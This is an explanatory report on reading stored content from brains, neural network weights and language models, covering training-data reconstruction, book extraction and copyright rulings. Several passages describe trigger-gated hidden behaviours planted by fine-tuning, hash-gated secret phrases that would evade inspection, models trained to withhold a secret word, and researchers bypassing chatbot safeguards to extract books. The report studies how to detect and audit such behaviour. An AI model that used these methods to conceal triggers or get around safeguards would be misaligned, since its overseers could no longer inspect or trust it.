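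A weaker alternative is to look for activity that varies with both the stimulus and the person's response. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* does this by showing people random fragments of an image and recording which fragments affect both brain activity and behaviour. This rules out signals unrelated to the response, but a signal that has no effect on the response can still pass the test if it varies with one that does.

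Rissman and colleagues' decoder passes this weaker test, since it predicted what people said about the faces. But it relied partly on areas of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, which other studies have linked to weighing evidence and making decisions. The decoder may have been detecting a decision about the face, while the memory was stored elsewhere.

When one decoder works for both pictures and text, the result is just as hard to interpret. Reviewers of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* point out that it does not necessarily reveal a shared, abstract code, because people may picture what they read or silently describe what they see.

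### How well people know their own memories

Brains can remember without solving these problems because their own circuits read the stored content, and those circuits adapted to the content as it was stored. People can also answer questions about a memory that nobody prepared for, such as whether it was raining, while no decoder can answer nearly as wide a range of questions.

People can report on a wide range of things without reporting them accurately. Levin gives several examples of confabulation, in which people sincerely produce a false account to make sense of what has happened. A patient who laughs because a clinician has switched on an electrode in their brain may say that they were thinking of a joke. People with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres explain movements of their left hand just as confidently, although the hemisphere that produces speech had no part in them. These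 errors about why someone acted show that a fluent answer need not come from a stored record, but they do not show that records of past events are usually wrong.

False memories are more direct evidence. Roediger and McDermott (1995) read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired". In the first experiment, people recalled a related word that wasn't on the list, such as "sleep", about 40% of the time. We would expect this from pattern completion, because the listed words are all good cues for "sleep". Murphy and Rissman report that true and false recognition produce heavily overlapping brain activity, especially when the false item fits the gist of what people studied. Some studies have found more activity in sensory areas for true memories, but the results are mixed.

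A decoder fitted to people's judgements will therefore tend to repeat their mistakes. It might catch someone who is lying about a face they recognise, provided they don't resist, but it can't be relied on to correct a witness who is sincerely mistaken. An outsider might still sometimes do better than the memory's owner, as experimenters did when they used light to activate silent engrams in mice. In another experiment with neck cameras, people previewed some of the photographs a day before the scan. According to Murphy and Rissman, activity in one brain network better indicated whether people had lived through an event, while activity in another better indicated whether they had previewed the picture. If that holds up, a scan could help someone who can no longer tell an experience from a photograph of it.

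Rainey, in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, objects that brain data could never be enough to decode a thought, because the thought's content depends partly on the world outside. He uses Putnam's Twin Earth, where the metal people call gold has a different chemical structure. Two people with matching brains, one on each planet, could both remember a gold ring, but their memories would be about different metals. If this is right, a decoder also needs facts about the owner's surroundings, which an observer can collect without interacting with the brain. The owner has no advantage over the observer here, since someone moved to Twin Earth overnight would not notice the difference.

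Rainey also draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person relies on it the way others rely on their brains. An outsider can read such a notebook without a scanner and without the owner recalling anything.

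## The weights of trained neural networks

A trained neural network consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a rule for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples, so any information the network retains from the examples after training is in the weights. Anyone with the file of weights can read each one exactly and make unlimited copies of the network, neither of which neuroscientists can do with a brain. The remaining difficulty is working out from the weights what the examples were.

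### A network of four units

In the network that matched faces with names, each pattern added 1 to the connection between two units if their signs matched and subtracted 1 if they differed. One pattern's contributions form its outer product with itself. A four-unit network that follows the same rule is small enough for an observer to work backwards from its weights.

Suppose the network has stored the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Units 1 and 2 match in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2, and so is the weight between units 3 and 4. The units in any other pair match in the first pattern and differ in the second, so the weight between them is 0.

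An observer who knows the rule, and knows that the network stored two patterns, can recover them from these weights. A weight of 2 means that the two units had the same value in both patterns, so each pattern must have the form (a, a, b, b). A weight of 0 between the two halves means that a and b matched in one pattern and differed in the other. One pattern was therefore (1, 1, 1, 1) or its negative, and the other was (1, 1, −1, −1) or its negative. This is static reading even in the strict sense, since the observer never simulates the network.

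The weights don't show whether the network stored a pattern or its negative, because they depend only on products of pairs of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern leaves those products unchanged. Probing the network would not help either, because its behaviour depends only on its weights and it recalls a pattern and its negative equally well.

The observer also had to know how many patterns the network had stored. Four units allow 16 patterns, which form eight pairs of opposites. If the network then stored one pattern from each pair, the eight contributions to every connection would cancel, leaving the weights unchanged.

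### Why larger networks are harder to read

If a network stores 45 patterns, a weight of 5 means that two units matched in 25 of them and differed in 20, but it does not show which 25. All the weights together may still determine this, since a network of 1,500 units has more than 1.1 million weights and the 45 patterns consist of only 67,500 signs. But the network has about 10⁴⁵¹ possible states, too many for an observer to test one by one.

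Standard algebra quickly narrows the search to combinations of the stored patterns, but infinitely many sets of 45 such combinations would produce the same weights. The stored set differs from the others in consisting entirely of 1s and −1s, so the observer has to know in advance that the patterns contain only those values.

Camilli and Mézard recover the patterns in *Matrix factorization with neural networks* (2022) by searching for the network's own low-energy states. A state's energy is the sum of each weight times the signs of the two units it joins, with the sign of the total reversed. In the four-unit network, the lowest energy is −4, and only the two stored patterns and their negatives have it. In a larger network, the stored patterns are also close to low-energy states, as long as the network doesn't store too many patterns.

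The search starts from a random state at a high temperature, so units often flip even when this raises the energy. The program then lowers the temperature until the state stops changing. If the final energy is higher than theory predicts for a stored pattern, the program has probably got stuck in a state that resembles no stored pattern, so it starts again. Otherwise it accepts the state, subtracts its outer product from the weights and looks for the next pattern.

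Each subtraction reduces the interference between patterns, but it also adds an error if the accepted state was slightly wrong. Camilli and Mézard calculate that the reduction in interference outweighs the added error. With three patterns for every 100 units and some noise in the weights, the predicted accuracy rises from 0.9971 for the first pattern to 0.9996 for the last, where 1 is perfect. In a network of 1,300 units, that is about two wrong signs in the first pattern and usually none in the last. Their simulations agreed with the theory.

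The number of restarts needed grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the method works only for networks of up to about 1,500 to 2,200 units. In a follow-up, *The Decimation Scheme for Symmetric Matrix Factorization* (2023), Camilli and Mézard also tested a different algorithm, which found patterns only if it started from a state that already resembled them. An observer who doesn't know the patterns can't supply such a state.

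Searching for a Hopfield network's low-energy states is close to running a copy of the network, because the network itself recalls a pattern by moving to states of lower energy. But the search program needs no outside cue. Camilli and Mézard note that neurobiologists want a similar way to retrieve what a network has stored from its connections and their strengths. Seung hoped to retrieve a bird's song this way.

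### Training images from a classifier

Networks that sort images usually learn by gradient descent, which changes all the weights a little at a time in the direction that most reduces errors on the training examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that an observer can sometimes recover the training images from the weights.

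They relied on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes. It applies if multiplying all the weights by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, and if training continues long after the network has classified every example correctly. Apart from their overall scale, the weights then approach values that satisfy

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

Here θ is the full list of weights, xᵢ is a training image, and yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the image's class. Φ is the network's output, and ∇Φ lists how quickly that output changes with each weight. Each λᵢ is zero or positive, and is positive only if the image lies on the margin, among those the network only just classifies correctly. The weights are therefore a sum of contributions from individual images, much as a Hopfield network's weights are a sum of contributions from individual patterns.

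The observer knows θ and has to find the images and the λs. A program starts with random images, calculates the right-hand side and measures how far it is from the actual weights. It then adjusts the images and the λs to reduce the difference, and repeats. One network that Haim and colleagues tested had about 4.1 million weights, which gives the same number of equations. Its 500 training images contained only about 1.5 million numbers, so the weights could plausibly determine them.

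That network had learned to tell animals from vehicles in small colour photographs. A second, also trained on 500 images, had learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of noisy images that closely resembled training images. Simpler methods did much worse. When the team displayed the weights of individual first-layer neurons as pictures, at most three or four looked like training images. Searching for inputs that gave the highest or lowest output, which is a form of probing, produced only blurred examples of each class.

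To calculate ∇Φ, the program must run its candidate images through a copy of the network, so the method is not strictly static reading. However, it needs no information about how the original network responded to any input.

An outsider would also find it harder than Haim and colleagues did to tell which reconstructions to trust. They ran the search 100 times with 1,000 candidate images each time, then picked the best results by comparing them with the true training images. In a smaller test with 20 points on a circle, they instead discarded candidates with a low λ, without using the true points, and approximately recovered all 20.

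The method recovers only images on the margin, since the others have a λ of zero and drop out of the equation. It also worked less well as the number of training images grew. Haim and colleagues could not explain why the search found real images, because nothing guaranteed that the equation had only one solution.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the method to networks with more than two classes and to other training objectives. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applies it to small classifiers that take their input from a large image model, such as CLIP. The method first recovers the numbers that the large model produced for each training image and then converts them into a picture. For CLIP, the conversion uses an image generator, whose pictures can show the right kind of object even when the reconstruction is poor.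 Some of what appears in these pictures comes from the generator, just as some of the story decoder's output comes from its language model.

Some methods also use a static record of weights from before training. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reports reconstructions that look identical to the original images, but the observer needs the last layer's initial weights as well as all the final weights. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes a method by Loo and colleagues that also uses both initial and final weights. An observer with both records can separate what training changed from the random initial values.

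According to *ImpMIA* (2025), reconstructions based on Haim and colleagues' equation have worked only with training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly with simple networks. Large language models train on far more data.

### What the observer has to know already

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that the equation usually has many solutions. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that splitting an image in two can turn one set of images that satisfies the equation into another. For example, if an image has a λ of 2 and one of its pixels has a brightness of 0.5, an observer could replace it with two images that each have a λ of 1, one with that pixel at 0.3 and the other at 0.7. As long as the same neurons respond to all three images, each contribution varies linearly with brightness, so the total stays the same (0.3 + 0.7 = 2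 × 0.5) and the new set fits the weights equally well. An observer can also merge two images into an average, and the failed reconstructions in the team's experiments did look like averages of several training images.

The alternatives can be arbitrarily far from the real training images if those images don't cover the full range of possible images. For example, the corner pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are always black, with a brightness of 0, and a network that satisfies the equation gives them no weight. One of the two replacement images could therefore have a corner brightness of 1,000 and the other −1,000, and both would still be consistent with the weights.

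But an observer who knows that brightness can't be negative can rule them out, because the two corners must average 0 and so must both be 0. Haim and colleagues used this kind of knowledge when they penalised pixel values outside the valid range in their search. In this report's terms, the range is part of the key. It contains far too little information to have supplied 500 photographs, so the images they recovered did come from the weights.

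Refael and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters by adding a constant to every pixel before training, without telling the observer. The reconstructions vaguely resembled a few of the training images when the constant was 0.5, and failed completely when it was 5. Adding a secret constant might therefore protect private images, although the team accepts that an attacker might be able to infer it from the network.

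They also prove that the alternatives can lie further from the real images as a network comes closer to satisfying the equation. Haim and colleagues, however, had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both findings can be right, because Haim and colleagues' search used prior knowledge, which the proof leaves out.

The starting point of the search can also determine the result. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) shows that a search that starts near a training image can recover it, but that other starting points can produce natural-looking images that weren't in the training set. Someone who finds a convincing face in a network's weights therefore can't be certain the network trained on it.

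In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for networks whose weights do determine the images. They consider networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the pixels and raises it to a power. If the power is 1, the equation determines only a weighted sum of all the images, and if it is 2, only a weighted sum of their outer products. This second sum is the same kind of table as the weights of a Hopfield network, and like those weights, it does not distinguish an image from its negative.

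Shen and colleagues prove that, for the third power and higher, the weights determine every image on the margin if the network is wide enough. They call the required width moderate, but for the third power it is at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons for images with d pixels. That is 307,720 neurons for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, compared with 1,000 in each hidden layer of the networks that Haim and colleagues read. The condition also fails if some pixel is black in every image, so the proof doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues' result about unused parts of the range.

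Even then, some ambiguity about signs remains, although the theorem's statement omits this. With the third power, a picture labelled "animal" makes exactly the same contribution as its negative labelled "vehicle". Knowing that brightness can't be negative would resolve this too.

### Reading language models

A language model's weights are as easy to copy as a small classifier's. Much of the research on language models' internals so far has tried to find out how the models work rather than which documents they trained on, and most of it has examined activations, the temporary values a model calculates while processing text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues for studying the weights as well, because training changes them directly.

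Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a small language model with 67 million weights. They split each table of weights into a sum of simple pieces, each the outer product of two lists of numbers. Infinitely many splits are possible, just as infinitely many sets of combinations fitted the Hopfield weights. The team looked for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any given text. Their program runs text through the model and removes pieces that seem not to matter, choosing the removals most likely to change the output. It then revises the pieces so that the output changes as little as possible.

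The method therefore relies on running inputs through the model, even though it describes the weights. Many of the resulting pieces have a recognisable role. One pair, for instance, responds to "it" together with a verb such as "is". The team also used the pieces to manually change how the model predicts words about emotions, which is evidence that they had correctly identified what some of the weights do. But these pieces reveal little about particular past events, because a mechanism for choosing between "his" and "her", for example, could have come from almost any large collection of English text.

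*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a similar idea to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. It addresses the problem of multiple solutions by tying each piece to the activations it reads or writes. This also requires running text through the model, because activations exist only while the model is processing text.

Observers have a better chance of finding out about a particular event from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower set of texts. An observer who has the weights from before and after can subtract one set from the other, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning.

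In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of models, each to write about a hidden topic. One model wrote about basketball, but only if the message began with a code whose first three digits were 432. The team then used 4,660 of these models to train an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, that makes a fine-tuned model name its hidden topic. They tested the adapter on 100 other models.

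On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers scored 4.76 on average. In a comparison test, another language model tried to guess the topic from each fine-tuned model's replies to 20 ordinary questions, asked without the code. Its guesses scored 1.38. The adapter could also name the topic when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though it had not been trained on such triggers.

This method also gives the model an input, the question "What topic were you trained on?", but the question is the same for every model and contains no information about the topic. The adapter serves as the key, and it worked on 100 models that were not used to fit it. However, an adapter trained to report hidden topics was almost useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and another trained to summarise those stories could not report hidden topics.

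*Diff Mining* (2026) examines a model's predictions instead of its weights. It runs ordinary web text through the model before and after fine-tuning and records which next words have become more likely. If "oven" and "flour" keep gaining probability even in articles about football, the fine-tuning texts were probably about baking. The observer doesn't need to guess the subject in advance but does have to run both versions of the model. Researchers can also recover some training text word for word by prompting a model, as the next section describes.

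### A password that nobody can read back

A complete record can determine its content without giving anyone a practical way to read it. For example, a website can check passwords by storing only a hash of each one, a string of characters that a fixed public procedure calculates from the password. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, turns "password" into a string of 64 characters that begins 5e884898. When a customer logs in, the website hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash.

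A thief who copies a website's file of password hashes has everything the website stored and knows how the hashes were computed. Checking a guess takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate a password from its hash. If the password consists of 12 random letters and digits, trying every possibility at ten billion guesses a second would take about 10,000 years. The website can't work out the password from the hash either, although it can check whether the password entered at each login is correct.

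The hash contains enough information to identify the password, unlike a message encrypted with a one-time pad when the observer lacks the key. There are about 3 × 10²¹ passwords of this kind and about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so almost certainly only one password fits. What the observer already knows about likely contents also matters here. If the customer has chosen "password", a thief will find it almost immediately, because it is one of the first guesses anyone would try.

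Haim and colleagues' search works on images because a nearly correct candidate usually fits the weights better than a completely wrong one, so the program can improve a bad guess step by step. This doesn't work on a password hash, because changing one letter of the password changes the hash beyond recognition, and a thief can't tell that a guess was close.

Observers can also check guesses against a network's weights. *ImpMIA* picks out the images in a pool that best satisfy Haim and colleagues' equation, to determine which were in the training set. This doesn't require searching for unknown images, but it can only identify training images that the observer already has.

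A neural network could hide something in the same way as the website. An observer could find the three-digit codes in Goel and colleagues' experiment by trying all 1,000. But networks can compute hashes, so a designer could build one that behaves differently only when the hash of a phrase in the input matches a value in its weights. Someone who understood the weights could see that a secret phrase existed and could check any guess at it. If the phrase was long and random, they would have no practical way to find it by reading the weights or probing the network.

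## Text memorised by language models

Training a language model on ordinary documents can leave whole passages stored in its weights, even if nobody designed it to store text. Typing the first few words of a stored passage is sometimes enough to get the rest. The weights are only numbers, however, so someone who searched them for the passage would not find readable text.

### How a cue brings back a passage

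A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a score for every token that could come next. A token's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each possible token's score. Suppose a training document contains "The spare key is under the third stair", and after "under the third" the model gives "door" a score of 2, "floor" a score of 1 and "stair" a score of 0. If these were the only options, "stair" would have a probability of 9%. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the score of the token that came next in the document. If this raises the score of "stair" to 6 and leaves the other two unchanged, its probability becomes 98%.

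The same weights calculate the scores for every other text, so no part of the file contains the sentence written out. Training only makes certain words much more likely to follow certain others. To write text, a program picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Each recovered token helps cue the next, so a few opening words can be enough to recover a long passage, much as a face was enough to recover a name in the eight-unit network.

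### Measuring extraction

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a training passage if someone could reconstruct the passage by examining the model in any way. This definition would also cover reconstructing images from weights. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage, so extractable memorisation is the part of the memorised text that some prompt can elicit.

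The standard test comes from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others. It splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the model reproduces the suffix exactly when always picking the most likely next token. Carlini and his colleagues found that models reproduced more of their training text when they were larger or were given longer prefixes. Carlini also argued that a long and distinctive passage can be extracted only if the model has stored it.

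That test gives only a yes or a no, but programs often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Cooper and colleagues instead use the probability p of getting the whole suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the chance that it generates the exact passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

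The two tests can give different results. If each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, always picking the most likely token reproduces the passage every time, while picking tokens at random according to their probabilities takes nearly 200 attempts on average. In another passage, 49 of the correct tokens might have a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.4, with a wrong token in its position at 0.5. Always picking the most likely token then never reproduces the passage, but random picking does so about 24% of the time.

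An observer can find p without repeated attempts by running the complete passage through a copy of the model once and noting the probability it gives to each of the passage's tokens. The observer must already have the passage, so this method can confirm a suspected text but not discover an unknown one.

### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies used for training. The team chose half of the 200 at random. The other half included popular and obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, which developed the Llama models.

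For each book, the team took 100 tokens at a time, used the first 50 as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50, the suffix. They then moved ten characters along and repeated the process, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

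The table shows how much of two books lay within suffixes that reached a higher threshold. The books are *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had been trained on Books3. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
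|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A model can be trained on a book and keep almost none of it in extractable form. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 96% of *Harry Potter*, effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 49% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books. Two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, could reproduce only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*.

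Averages conceal these differences. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3. A model can have an average this low and still have stored an entire novel, though defendants in copyright cases have used such averages to call memorisation a rare bug.

Even complete coverage doesn't show that anyone could extract the whole book in one run, because each test supplied 50 tokens of the real text. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program searched for a highly probable continuation, 50 tokens at a time, and kept only the latest 3,000 tokens as input, so the opening words were soon no longer part of the input. They also had to add the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The program produced a nearly exact copy of the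 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

Someone who had never read the book could have obtained its text this way. They would have had more trouble knowing whether to trust the text, since Cooper and colleagues tried several settings and could compare the output with the real book. The team describes this book as an extreme case that does not represent most of those they tested.

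### Checking that the prompt did not supply the text

A model that correctly continues "1, 2, 3, 4" for 50 tokens may just be counting. Before treating a correct continuation as stored content, researchers have to rule out that the prompt made it easy to predict. This is the earlier requirement that content must not come from the key. The regenerated *Harry Potter* meets it because six tokens, some chapter headings and about 100 lines of ordinary code cannot contain a novel.

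For the shorter passages, Cooper and colleagues ran the Llama models on four books that the models could not have memorised, because they were published in 2025, after the training data ended. One was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which gave about 62,000 passages. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability as high as 10⁻¹³%, a trillionth of the threshold for extraction, even with a prompt of 800 tokens.

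Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce text from only four places in *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. All four were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised these from other sources. An extracted passage is therefore good evidence that a model trained on those words, but not that it trained on a particular book containing them.

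### When extraction fails

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% when given 800-token prompts. Testing with only the shorter prompts would have missed most of the text the model had stored.

The threshold also excludes some passages that the model has probably memorised. A suffix with a probability of 0.01% is not counted, although it is at least 100 billion times more likely than any ordinary suffix from *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Testing for exact matches misses passages that the model would reproduce with one word changed. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on memorisation.

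Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of the rest of Coates's book, but no prompt length tested recovered one long stretch, and longer prompts brought diminishing returns. These repeated failures are some evidence that the model kept little of that stretch. No finite set of prompts can prove this, just as a thousand presses cannot prove that a one-button box contains no counter.

Another reason for caution is that commercial chatbots can refuse to output text that they are able to produce. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, whose developers keep the weights private. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the beginning of a book, such as *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and asked for the rest of the passage. If the reply scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the real text, they repeatedly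 asked the model to continue.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Extraction did not always succeed. The researchers also chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, so the amounts they recovered do not show how much each model had stored relative to the others.

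### The Munich ruling

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London each decided whether a trained model was a copy of works it had trained on. In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. GEMA showed that ChatGPT would produce them in reply to simple questions such as "What is the refrain of [song title]" (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*).

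German and EU copyright law covers reproduction "in any form", so the court had to decide whether the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, contained the lyrics in a fixed form from which someone could reproduce them. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify specific data in the models that corresponded to the lyrics. It also argued that a model produces only probabilities, and that the output text depends on the user's prompt and on random choices among tokens.

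On 11 November the court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence, so comparing the outputs with the originals was enough to show memorisation. The court stated that the lyrics "are reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that it did not need to settle how memorisation works in detail. It thus accepted probing as proof of storage and did not require anyone to read the lyrics from the weights.

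The appeal to randomness is also weak when one token has nearly all the probability, because choosing at random then makes little difference. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the court as finding that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%".

The court found two separate reproductions of the lyrics, one in the model and one in the chatbot's answers. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers because users had asked only simple questions. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), this exception covered copies made while preparing the training data but not the training itself. The court reasoned that lyrics remaining in a finished model no longer serve any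 analysis.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended meaning by applying it to incidental memorisation. This legal objection is reasonable, but a model may have stored a song even if the law should not call the result a copy. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported on 28 April 2026 that OpenAI was appealing. OpenAI also disputes the storage, maintaining that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up. However, statistical relationships can be specific enough to determine every word of a song.

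The same Munich chamber ruled largely for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. The case concerned the music of six songs, including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that GEMA's prompts contained the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno argued that such prompts narrowed the possible results and that general musical patterns accounted for any similarity. This argument has some merit because lyrics suggest a rhythm, but they don't determine a melody. Entering the lyrics of songs released after the model's training would have been a useful control. The chamber found that the model reproduced the songs both internally and in its outputs.

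### The London ruling

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Stability didn't deny using Getty's photographs for training. Getty dropped its claim about that copying during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Getty said it did so because Stability had agreed to block the prompts that produced those images.

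The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in an "infringing copy", including one made abroad and then imported. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the model's weights in the United Kingdom. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim that the model stored any of its photographs.

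On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She held that copying photographs while making a model was not enough to make the finished model an infringing copy. Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision* (2025) quotes her finding that Stable Diffusion "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works. Wiggin (2025) quotes a passage in which she describes the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learned during training.

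Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* draws a sharp contrast between the two rulings. The courts do describe weights differently, but they also had different evidence. In Munich, GEMA presented the lyrics of nine songs and outputs that matched them. In London, Getty had dropped its claim about outputs and didn't allege storage, so nobody had to show whether the model could reproduce a given photograph. Cooper and colleagues' results for books suggest that the same model can reproduce some works and not others. GPT-4 could have stored the nine songs' lyrics even if Stable Diffusion didn't store the photographs in Getty's case.

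The London judgment is less convincing as a general account of weights, because "patterns and features" can include patterns specific to one work. Some outputs from early versions of Stable Diffusion carried Getty's watermarks, which the judge found to be a limited infringement of Getty's trade marks. The model had therefore kept something recognisable from Getty's collection, but a watermark appears on huge numbers of photographs, so reproducing one is not evidence that the model stored any particular photograph.

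In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she said has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November.

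Mills & Reeve, a law firm, expected the appeal to depend on two questions: whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained no copies. The firm suggested that the Munich ruling, though not binding in the United Kingdom, could be relevant to the second question. But if the Court of Appeal decides that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work, Getty could win on that point without anyone establishing what the weights store.

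## Language models' reports about their own states

The Munich court worked out what a model had stored from the model's output. An observer could also ask a chatbot what it has memorised or whether it is withholding anything, but the answer can be convincing whether or not it is true. Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can produce similar descriptions of themselves.

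An observer can check a model's report about its own states by running the model, or a copy of it, and recording its activations. For each token, these form a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers (usually dozens) reads the list and adds to its values. After the last layer, the model converts the list into scores for possible next tokens.

### Fitting a decoder and checking it

Suppose researchers want to tell from a model's activations whether it is reading French or English. They run it on sentences in both languages and record one layer. If the layer had only two numbers, they might average (3, 1) for French and (1, 1) for English. Only the first average differs, so a simple decoder could classify a sentence as French whenever the first number is above 2. Real decoders weigh thousands of numbers, and researchers test them on new sentences.

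A decoder can pass that test by computing something that the model never did. If the activations identify each word, for example, a powerful decoder could memorise which words are verbs, even if the model doesn't use the distinction. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. Researchers assign each word a random label and train the same kind of decoder to predict those labels. The model can't have computed the random labels, so a decoder that predicts them well must be memorising each word's label. Only the margin by which the decoder does better on the real task is evidence about the model.

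Even a decoder with a large margin may be reading something the model doesn't use, as can happen with brain scans. Researchers can test this by changing the activation. If they subtract (2, 0) while the model reads a French sentence and it continues in English, the model was probably using the number they changed. They also need to try random changes of the same size, since any large enough change can disrupt the output. If the model continues in French, the result is less informative, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

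### Asking for a secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared questioning and decoding as ways to uncover a harmless secret. They fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about one word, such as "smile", but never said the word or confirmed a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

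The team decoded the word with the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate layer's activations into token scores as if they had come from the last layer. They had each model write a reply, averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the reply, and picked the token with the highest average. They excluded words that appeared in the reply, since the model never outputs its secret word.

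| Method | Models whose word it found on at least one of ten prompts | Correct attempts overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret word is", after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Asking for hints and having another model guess | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess per prompt | 35% | 16.5% |
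| Logit lens, five guesses per prompt | 75% | 35% |

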